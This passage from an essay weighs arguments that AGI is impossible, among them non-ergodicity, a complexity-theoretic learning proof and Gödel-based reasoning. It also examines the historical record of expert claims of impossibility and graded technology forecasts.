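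Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, divides arguments about language models more finely in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). He separates the claims that human-level language is uncomputable, that computing it would take too long, that a model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data, that a model could not represent it, and that it isn't computation at all. He finds that surprisingly many arguments amount to the claim about learning, even when their authors seem to be claiming something stronger.

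Many arguments that AGI is impossible contain a real theorem, which makes them look certain. Their weak point is usually the premise that connects the theorem to actual brains or machines, and an informed opponent will normally attack that premise.

We can sometimes show that an argument is flawed before anyone finds the flaw, by looking for something it wrongly rules out. For example, someone might argue that nobody can learn a language from examples, because a language has infinitely many sentences and a learner hears only finitely many. Small children learn languages, so the argument must be wrong somewhere.

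Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that neural networks cannot produce AGI at any scale, and then outlines what genuine machine intelligence would require. Even if the whole argument is right, it rules out only one route to AGI.

### Landgrebe and Smith: systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith start from the premise that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody can obtain an adequate model of it. They say human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system evolves, exchanges energy with its environment, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can model it only partially, approximately and for limited purposes,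 and conclude that no program can do what people do.

The formal core of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one history, followed for long enough, equals the average across all possible histories. To show how this can fail, they borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth goes up by a factor of 1.5 or down by a factor of 0.6. Across many players, the average growth factor per round is

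½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going wins about half her rounds and loses about half, so her long-run growth factor per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

and she loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, yet a player who has won exactly half her rounds has 52 cents. About six players in seven have lost money. A few very lucky ones pull up the average, which therefore tells an ordinary player almost nothing about her own prospects.

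Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A learning program searches for the formula with the smallest average error on its training examples. Statistical theory gives reason to expect a similarly small error on new cases if they come from the same fixed distribution as the examples. They argue that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so new cases will always come from a different distribution, and a small error in training doesn't guarantee a small error later.

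The argument has two gaps. First, a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. A program of a few lines simulates the gamble perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably warn against generalising from the gamble to real complex systems, but this means that non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model. The argument has to depend on the other features of complex systems, and the essay gives no comparable mathematics for those. Second, having no guarantee of success does not make failure certain. Someone who learned to drive in Toronto usually copes in Naples, even though she has no statistical guarantee that she will.

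The main theoretical reply to them comes from physics. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finitely realizable physical system, an idea now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The brain is such a system, the reply continues, and it changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system evolves under the operator

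U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and interactions, and ħ is a constant of nature. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer could simulate this evolution as precisely as anyone likes, so nothing in principle stops a machine from doing what a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that modern physics doesn't support it. They add that it helps only someone who already has H and the starting state. For a brain, that means specifying roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could take the measurements. This is a strong answer, and it makes the barrier they allege a practical one.

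They also say that an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This point is much weaker, because every human also lives through only one history and cannot predict an open environment, yet we call humans intelligent.

The difficulty of measuring 10²⁶ particles rules out copying a particular brain, but an AGI might not require such a copy. The argument depends more on the premise that a machine can match what people do only if somebody first obtains an adequate model of the human system that does it. Landgrebe and Smith support this premise by noting that intoxication and brain disease impair thinking even though they disturb only part of the system. That is good evidence that a human brain needs all its parts, but we can infer little from it about a device with different parts.

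The success of a Go program counts against the premise, because nobody had to model a Go master's brain to build it. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) describes how the program learned to outplay people by playing millions to billions of games and scoring its own moves. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this method works only where a machine can score the results automatically, as in a game. They may be right that it will not extend to the rest of life, but that is a testable claim about one training method.

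The brain is also a problem for their argument. They write that it can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with a non-ergodic world, although nobody has had equations for that world. They would say that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run a mathematical model. But engineers don't write a neural network's model either. An optimisation procedure finds it, often in a form they cannot understand. Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no such procedure could find a model that copes with new conditions, and at most they have shown that nobody can guarantee it will.

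Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that poor test results fill this gap. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that includes code never made public, leading models scored about 23% when the test was released, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older public test. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the new tasks were also longer and harder, and they acknowledge that models keep making measurable but more modest progress on tests that resist leaks.

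### What became of the premise about dialogue

In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith had based the same conclusion on a premise that was easier to check. They argued that nobody can model human dialogue mathematically, so no program can master it, and that AGI is therefore impossible because it would have to master dialogue. They named three hurdles they called insurmountable: dialogue does not fit any known type of mathematical model, it varies too much for anyone to collect enough training data, and the words alone do not contain the interpretation a listener has to supply.

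Landgrebe and Smith's harsh review of the chatbots of the time was largely fair. The programs gave bland, repetitive answers and became less coherent as a conversation went on. They wrote that anyone could tell immediately from either flaw that XiaoIce, a popular Microsoft chatbot, was not human. They also noted that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had answered only 4.1% of test questions correctly. They thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, would not work for chatbots because nobody could define a meaningful reward for conversation.

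Those descriptions are out of date. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject and refer to what the other person said earlier. GPT-2's successors are first trained on the same task, predicting the next piece of text, but with vastly more data and computing power. Developers also found a usable reward by having people rate a model's answers, then training the model to produce answers they would rate highly.

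This progress does not strictly refute the 2019 argument, which concerned dialogue "in its full generality". A defender can say that language models still make mistakes, so none has mastered such dialogue. Landgrebe and Smith also expected chatbots to be useful, and predicted that they would eventually satisfy a double-digit percentage of customer requests. But they made stronger claims than their conclusion needed. If the lack of data and of explicit interpretations were as crippling as they said, machines should not have come nearly this far.

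They also held that only a machine with AGI could chat with its users seamlessly and appropriately. Anyone who thinks current chatbots do this has to either accept that AGI exists or reject the premise, and most people would reject the premise. In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith still list dialogue among the most important human capacities, but their argument now depends on non-ergodic environments, where it is much harder to say what success would look like.

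Their recent essay ends with practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness and for which, they say, no suitable training data could ever exist. The computer scientist Peter Denning also argued in 2026 from tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but cannot put into words. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made know-how central to his criticism of AI decades earlier. But machines can sometimes learn what people cannot state. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a friend's face, yet programs learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs. Anyone making this argument must therefore also show that a machine could not acquire the skill from recordings of skilled people or from its own practice. That is a practical barrier, and engineers can test it one skill at a time.

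### The Ingenia theorem

Landgrebe and Smith use some mathematics in their argument, while van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to offer a full mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They concede that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some algorithm behaves as people do. But they claim that finding such an algorithm by learning from examples of human behaviour is intractable.

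A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰, which is too many to be practical.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something that a human being might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random guess would:

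Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s contains the human-like ones for situation s. If two behaviours out of ten are human-like, guessing succeeds 20% of the time and Ingenia's program has to do a little better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Ingenia only has to produce such a program with a probability that is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning.

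The argument then uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. The solver receives samples that each pair a string of bits x with a single bit y. Either some short, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver is promised that one of these is true and has to determine which.

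Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Somebody could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. He would run the method several times, check the resulting programs on fresh samples and keep the best one. If it beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist; if it did not, he could conclude with high confidence that there was none. Every step is fast, so he would have a fast solution to a problem that has none. Ingenia's method therefore cannot exist. (Like most results of this type, the proof depends on assumptions about computation that are widely believed but that nobody has proved.)

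The reduction works for the task as formally defined. But Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that nothing in it depends on human beings. One could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and the same steps would prove that no program can feasibly learn to classify them, though programs have done so successfully since 2012. In his even simpler example, the proof would make it intractable to learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

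Guerzhoy argues that the proof is flawed because D means two different things. In the informal description, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof, Ingenia's method has to work on whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which may look nothing like human behaviour. Computer scientists have long known that no fast method can learn everything. Human behaviour, however, is highly structured. For instance, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that some distributions are too hard to learn, but it doesn't show that the distribution of human behaviour is one of them.

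A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek, a Dutch journal of language studies, on a talk by van Rooij stated the theorem more cautiously. It said that learning a model of human cognition from examples is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers routinely make such assumptions. For example, they built assumptions about how pictures are organised into networks designed for images, and learning to classify photographs became feasible. Nobody knows whether equally helpful assumptions exist for human behaviour as a whole, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

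According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij defends the proof by saying that its distribution is not wholly arbitrary, because a fast process must be able to generate the samples. This does restrict the distribution, and human behaviour meets the restriction if people think by fast computation. But Guerzhoy replies that the restriction still allows far too many distributions. A fast process can also produce strings of symbols that no human would write, or scramble its output with a cryptographic function designed to stop anyone from learning the pattern.

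The original paper contains another possible answer. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish narrow tasks with a fixed set of problems from human abilities such as language and reasoning, which must handle an unlimited range of situations. They say that learning may work for simple situations but cannot scale up. This might seem to explain ImageNet, but it doesn't explain the brightness task, which stays easy however large the pictures get. The proof also never uses the unlimited range of situations that human abilities must handle.

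Language models are a closer test than photographs. Here the situation is the first part of something a person wrote, and the behaviour is the next word. Language models learn from samples to predict that word far better than chance, which is roughly what the theorem was supposed to rule out. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that an intractability result describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so success at a fixed size does not contradict it. But then the theorem does not establish at what size machines will fail, so it cannot support their statement that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades.

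They also write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. That would be a fair inference from a sound theorem, but if the theorem does not apply to human behaviour, the claim lets them dismiss any contrary result in advance.

Even a repaired theorem would rule out only one method, learning from samples of human behaviour. Ingenia's problem does not cover a machine that learns by trial and error, as the Go program did, or one that does professional work well but in ways no person would. Many definitions of AGI would accept the second machine. News coverage tends to omit these limits. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, first reported that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning, and shortly afterwards quoted van Rooij as calling the creation of AGI "impossible", with no mention of a method.

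Guerzhoy grants that nobody has proved human behaviour to be learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. But he thinks any attempt to repair their proof would face serious obstacles, starting with the need to define "human-like" precisely.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the human mind cannot be a computer program of any kind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. If they are right, much more fails than learning from data. Their starting point is the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It states that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list is sufficient to prove every truth of arithmetic. (A set of axioms is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial from it.)

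Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system M, a sentence G(M) that in effect means "M does not prove this sentence". If M is consistent, it doesn't prove G(M), and so G(M) is true. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) gives a sympathetic account of what Lucas and Penrose make of this. In outline, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Suppose that a program M captures everything a human mathematician can establish.
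2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence G(M) that M cannot prove.
3. The mathematician, who understands Gödel's reasoning, can see that G(M) is true.
4. So she can establish something that M cannot, and M does not capture her after all.

M could have been any program, so no program captures the mathematician.

The standard objection, often credited to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that step 3 overstates what the mathematician knows. Gödel's reasoning shows her that if M is consistent, then G(M) is true, and M can prove this too. To conclude that G(M) is true, she has to know that M is consistent. But M is by assumption a complete account of her mathematical reasoning, so she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

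People have no such guarantee. The logician Gottlob Frege believed that his axioms for arithmetic were consistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and nobody has shown that people can prove theirs. M might also be so long and complicated that the mathematician could study it for a lifetime without recognising it as a description of herself. The argument therefore does not rule out that she is a machine and cannot tell which one.

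*Paradigms for computation*, an essay on how people reason about computers, says it is too early to declare Lucas and Penrose wrong on the evidence, but argues that computers' progress in mathematics makes the outcome fairly clear. This progress undermines the idea that mathematical insight is beyond the reach of computers, but it isn't a counterexample. A machine could prove a hundred famous theorems and still have a Gödel sentence that it couldn't prove. So Lucas and Penrose's argument, unlike the Ingenia theorem, does not plainly rule out anything that exists, and one has to examine its steps to find its fault.

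If Penrose's argument were sound, it would rule out AGI on ordinary computers, but it might leave other routes open. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose suggests that human thinking may well be a kind of computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't carry out. Somebody might then build a device that uses the same physical process as the brain. It is also doubtful that AGI requires the disputed ability. A machine could do the work of lawyers, accountants and engineers without establishing its own Gödel sentence. As far as anyone knows, people don't use that ability in those jobs.

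### The argument from the brain

Believers in AGI argue that human beings have general intelligence and the human brain is a physical object, so the laws of physics permit a physical object with general intelligence. They conclude that engineers may one day build another. The same questions apply to this argument as to the deniers' arguments.

If human intelligence depends on nothing outside physics, then physics permits general intelligence. Many religious believers and some philosophers dispute that premise, but most of the deniers discussed here don't. Landgrebe and Smith call their position a version of strict materialism, van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is computation, and Penrose looks for the explanation of thought in physics. All of them can agree that physics permits general intelligence and still deny that people can build it in a computer.

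The conclusion therefore depends on the step from "nature has produced one" to "engineers can build one". That step is not safe in general. The Sun shows that physics permits a star 1.4 million kilometres across, but nobody concludes that engineers will make another. The brain is a more encouraging example because it weighs less than 1.5 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and consists of common elements. People have the material and energy to make something that works as well, but they don't know how.

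That knowledge may be hard to get. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that under certain conditions, complexity could make it impossible even in principle to explain an entirely physical system in terms of its parts. This gives Landgrebe and Smith some support, because scientists may be unable to model the brain even though it is physical. But people can build things they cannot explain, such as trained neural networks, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves discuss.

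Evolution is a better reply to them than the brain alone. It produced human beings without a model of the brain, so a process can produce general intelligence before anybody understands it. But evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, so its success doesn't show that a company could do the same in an acceptable time and at an acceptable price.

Guerzhoy also argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is an intractable problem, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or the standard assumption that hard problems have no fast solutions (P ≠ NP) is false. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption. But he leaves out a third possibility, which his own reply to van Rooij and colleagues suggests. A problem can be intractable in general while a particular case of it is easy, and the Earth may have been an easy case. If so, evolution's success would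 not be evidence for or against P ≠ NP, and it would show how little a general theorem about hard problems implies about human beings.

The argument from the brain also proves less than it seems to. At most, it shows that something very like a brain could be intelligent. An engineer who grew an intelligent organ from living cells would confirm it, though many people would hesitate to call that organ a machine. To conclude that a digital computer could be intelligent, a believer needs Deutsch's principle or something like it, or direct evidence from what computers do.

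### Why argument alone cannot settle "never"

Someone who accepts the objections to all three arguments for impossibility has lost three reasons to believe that AGI will never exist, but has not gained a reason to think that it will. People offered faulty proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three hundred years, but the theorem was true, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

How much a person's confidence that AGI will never happen should fall depends on how much of it rested on the arguments. Someone who said "never" only because of the Ingenia theorem should return to whatever they would have thought without it, but someone with independent grounds, such as a belief that the money will run out, can keep those.

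A sound argument could in principle establish that AGI will never be built, but it would need premises about what brains do, what data people can collect or what learning methods can find. People have to test such premises by observation, so the argument can't make its conclusion more certain than those premises.

An argument is even less likely to refute the claim that AGI will never be built. It could prove at most that AGI is possible, and something possible may still never be made, such as a sphere of gold a mile across. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". A proof of possibility may also come too late to matter. Guerzhoy thinks that if a system with human-level language ever appears, somebody will probably demonstrate it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

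## Checking the record of past claims of impossibility

Someone who can't judge the arguments against AGI can still ask how often experts have been right when they confidently said "never". People usually answer with a few stories in which an eminent scientist rules something out and somebody does it soon afterwards. The stories are mostly true, but most of the scientists claimed less than people remember. More seriously, people tell these stories because the experts were wrong, so the stories can't show how often that happens.

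### Flight

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, published an essay on flying machines in October 1903, less than two months before the Wright brothers flew. He asked whether engineers might eventually have to admit that flight was a problem people can never solve. He also asserted, more firmly, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forms of force could produce a practical machine for flying people long distances. He considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. The Wrights proved him wrong using spruce, cotton cloth and a petrol engine, all of which were already known when he wrote.

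The physicist Lord Kelvin supposedly declared in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but the line is hard to trace to anything he wrote. Two other remarks have better support. In an 1896 letter, he declined to join an aeronautical society because he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning. In a 1902 newspaper interview, he said that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful.

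These lists include Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Two years later they were flying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, tells the story in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). We know of the remark because Wright repeated it in a speech in 1908, and by then it made a good story about how unreliable predictions are. He had said it privately, and he kept working afterward. He may have meant it as a forecast, or he may have been venting his frustration after a bad season with the gliders.

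### Atomic energy

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing particles at them. Rutherford was right about that method, because nearly all the particles missed and an experiment used far more energy than it released.

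The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London, was annoyed by it, and thought of a way round the difficulty. If a neutron could split an atom and the atom released two neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, and the process would continue on its own. He didn't yet know of an element that would behave like this, and nobody discovered that uranium could be split until the end of 1938.

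The philosopher Toby Ord tells this story in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He writes in the main text that Szilard had the idea the next morning, but adds in a footnote that it may not have been the next day and that Szilard was reacting to Rutherford's speech. The timing is therefore less of a coincidence than it sounds, because Rutherford's denial helped prompt the idea that refuted it, but this is little reason to trust denials more. Ord also allows that Rutherford may have played the idea down on purpose because he could see its military uses. If so, the case shows that an expert's public statement may differ from his private estimate, and it is little evidence of how good that estimate was.

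The last standard case is Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". He was in charge when the first nuclear reactor started up in December 1942. 80,000 Hours' *#72*, the page for a podcast interview with Ord, tells the story in this short form. But when Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant by the phrase, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

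Yudkowsky restates Fermi's 10% estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. Events with a 10% probability sometimes happen, so we would need a fair sample of Fermi's other forecasts to know whether he estimated badly. His wording was certainly a failure, since most people take "remote possibility" to mean far less than 10%. If people who say AGI will never happen use "never" as loosely as Fermi used "remote", some of them may give AGI a higher probability than their audience would expect.

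| Who and when | What he doubted | Kind of claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Flight within fifty years | Not soon | He and his brother flew in 1903 |
| Kelvin, 1902 | Practically successful aeroplanes | Never practical | Airlines were carrying passengers by about 1920 |
| Newcomb, 1903 | Long flights with known materials, machinery and forces | Not by known means | Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909 |
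| Rutherford, 1933 | Useful power from atoms | Not practical, at least by the methods of the day | The first reactor ran in 1942, and power stations followed in the 1950s |
| Fermi, 1939 | A chain reaction in uranium | Unlikely (10%) | He ran one himself in 1942 |

Only Kelvin plainly said "never", and he was talking about practical success. None of the five claimed to have shown that the technology would violate a law of nature. The cases are therefore better evidence about claims that a technology is far off or impractical than about claims that it is impossible, although a listener in 1902 or 1933 would probably not have noticed the difference.

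### What Ord and Yudkowsky infer

Ord uses the cases to argue that we should put limited trust in leading authorities when they confidently dismiss a technology in public. If that means such statements can be badly wrong, even when the speaker knows more about the subject than anybody else, one good case is enough to prove it. This is worth proving to anyone who assumes that a famous scientist's "impossible" settles a matter.

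Yudkowsky concedes that people said powered flight was decades away when it really was. But he argues that an expert says "fifty years" when he can't see how to build the technology, and that he may be unable to see how either fifty years or two years before it is built. The feeling is the same each time, so the expert can infer almost nothing from it about the date.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect this in AI. First, progress depends on the people who know most, and the typical expert may not have heard of the idea that will work. Second, researchers tend to judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have. He thinks that when they say AGI is decades away, they are estimating how long it would take with current methods, even though machine learning tasks that take a research team months often become easy within about five years.

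This explains how an honest, well-informed expert can be confidently wrong, and it counts heavily against the reasoning "I can't see how anyone would do it, so nobody will." It doesn't weaken a claim of impossibility based on a tested theory. It also doesn't support people who believe the technology is coming, because not seeing how to do something is no sign that it is close.

Yudkowsky also points out that most people first learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. But governments had kept the work secret during the war, so the public's surprise is weak evidence of what people could have forecast with open information. The comparison would apply to AI only if the decisive work were done in secret.

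The small number of cases is another weakness. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all use the Fermi case, and Ord and Yudkowsky also share the other two. They probably overlap because they read one another. Clear failures by the relevant experts may also be harder to find than people suppose, but showing that would take a proper search.

### Why people remember the failures

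Suppose that over the past two centuries experts have confidently ruled out 10,000 things. If they were wrong about 1% of them, there are 100 mistakes to write about, and if they were wrong about half, there are 5,000. A writer who needs four good examples can find them in either case, so finding four hardly helps us decide between the two error rates.

A sample of four claims can be highly informative, but only if nobody chose them for their outcome. If somebody drew four of the 10,000 claims at random, the chance that all four were false would be one in 16 with an error rate of one half, and one in 100 million with an error rate of 1%.

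The stories can reasonably be defended, because aeroplanes and nuclear power would probably both be on a list of the 100 most important inventions in history. Leading experts therefore failed to foresee at least 2% of the most important inventions shortly before they arrived, which matters to anyone who thinks AGI would belong on that list. But the stories don't show how often the things experts denied later arrived, which is what someone listening to a denier of AGI needs to know. That proportion could be very low even if experts doubted many of the inventions that did arrive, because they may also have denied thousands of things that never came.

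Some past claims of impossibility have proved correct. In 1775, the Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining proposals for perpetual motion machines, along with claimed solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. Its members had no proof that any of these was impossible. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians proved that all three constructions are impossible, and physicists established the law that rules out perpetual motion. The Academy has been right for about 250 years, but people rarely cite this as an example of expert foresight.

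Whether chemists were right to deny that anybody could turn lead into gold depends on how the claim is worded. No chemical process does it, but physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from other metals in nuclear reactions, at a cost far above the gold's value. So "never by chemistry" and "never profitably" have held so far, but an unqualified "never" would have been wrong.

Even a complete list of experts' claims of impossibility would not let us score the experts fairly, because each claim can be marked only "refuted" or "not refuted yet". If r of n claims have been refuted so far, r/n is a lower limit on the proportion that are false, since others may be refuted later. People who trust experts and people who don't can look at the same list and disagree about all the open cases.

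*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reviews research on when expert judgement can be trusted. The most important condition is feedback, preferably quick, and it helps if the task comes up repeatedly. Experts who say a technology will never happen get feedback only if they are wrong, and it may come after they die. They therefore can't learn from practice how far to trust their own sense that something is impossible.

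### Studies that graded forecasts

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by grading every forecast in a list. But nearly all the lists graded this way consist of predictions that a technology will arrive, and a failed prediction of that kind is not the same as a correct claim that the technology never will.

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which named 100 technical innovations that were "very likely" by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities grade the forecasts independently on a five-point scale (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 "just wrong" and 5 "what were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate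 if its average grade was 2 or better.

About 45% of the forecasts passed. The graders gave their highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their lowest marks to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and digging, and cheap ground-based missile defence. Many of the forecasts were vague, and the graders disagreed widely about how many had come true.

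Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. To check whether they meant something weaker, Muehlhauser looks at a later page, where they list 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. The innovations on the first list had to be likelier than these, so they must have given each of them a probability above 83%. Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, since 45% of the forecasts on the first list were accurate.

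A skeptic in 1967 who answered "not by 2000" to every item on the list would have been right about 55 times in 100 without studying any of them, even though two well-informed men had chosen the items because they seemed almost certain. But some of the items he got right have arrived since 2000 or still may, so his score doesn't show how often "never" would have been right. If he had said "never" each time, about 45 of his claims would already have failed and none could have been marked correct.

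In the same book, Kahn and Wiener also listed ten "radical possibilities" that they did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever". Albright's experts did not grade these denials.

Forecasts by individual futurists generally score worse when a stranger grades them than when the futurist does. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements, put them in random order and recruited nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments. The volunteers marked 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify the rest. The researchers count the true and weakly true marks together as 42% correct, which they find impressive for such specific claims. Assessments that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). An admirer repeated the 86% score and linked to a public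 list of the predictions. A stricter reader went through that list and could give him only 7%.

These gaps are too large to be explained by a few doubtful cases. Graders disagree about how much credit to give a prediction when something roughly similar happened, or when it came true for a different reason. Anyone who quotes a success rate for futurists should therefore say who graded the predictions. Still, no grader independent of Kurzweil found accuracy close to what he claimed, so it seems safe to conclude that confident promises about technology fail often, and much more often than the people making them expect.

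### A collection of predictions about AI, and its correction

For AI, the usual source is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The paper uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

The predicted dates were spread over many decades, and experts often differed from one another by fifty years. Many predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. A date in that range is close enough to make the work sound important, but far enough away that the predictor will probably have changed jobs or retired by the time it passes. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save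 them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

People often cite the paper for the claim that experts predicted no differently from amateurs, but this claim rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to the way a spreadsheet had been built and read. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, agreed and explained that he had coded the data in one way while his co-author understood it in another. He added that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the claim, so readers should discount it there too. The correction means we can't use this comparison to judge whether experts predict AI better than anyone else. It doesn't show that they predict it well.

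By 2012, the dates in 15 of the 95 predictions had passed without human-level AI. These failures count against the people who made those predictions, but only a little in favour of "never", since anyone who expected AGI in 2060 would have foreseen the same 15 failures. The wider literature that Armstrong and Sotala surveyed included claims that AI is impossible, but their analysis of predicted dates excluded these claims because they had no dates, so it doesn't show how such claims have fared.

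### Dreyfus and the early critics of AI

The most famous denier in the history of AI is Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who argued from human know-how. He published his first attack, *Alchemy and AI*, in 1965 with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. The title compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had some early successes with chemicals and thought they were on the way to making gold.

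He was attacking considerable optimism. In 1955, four of the best-qualified people in the world proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. They thought ten men could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well informed, and say that such plausible predictions have rarely turned out so wrong. In 1957, the economist Herbert Simon, another pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

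Dreyfus described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he expected it to continue. He thought computers would have trouble with the ambiguity of ordinary language. People resolve this ambiguity using context and recognise objects by processes they aren't aware of, whereas the programs of the time followed explicit rules. He also said good chess programs were still a long way off. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965 and add that he was often right for the right reasons.

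Dreyfus went further and wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, that nothing could be done at the time directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to consider machines that were not digital. Chess is the clearest test of his claim about a limit. Within two years of the paper, Dreyfus, who was no master, lost a game to a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That took forty years instead of the ten Simon had promised, so Simon's prediction had failed long before. But computers had also been far from the limit that Dreyfus thought they might be near.

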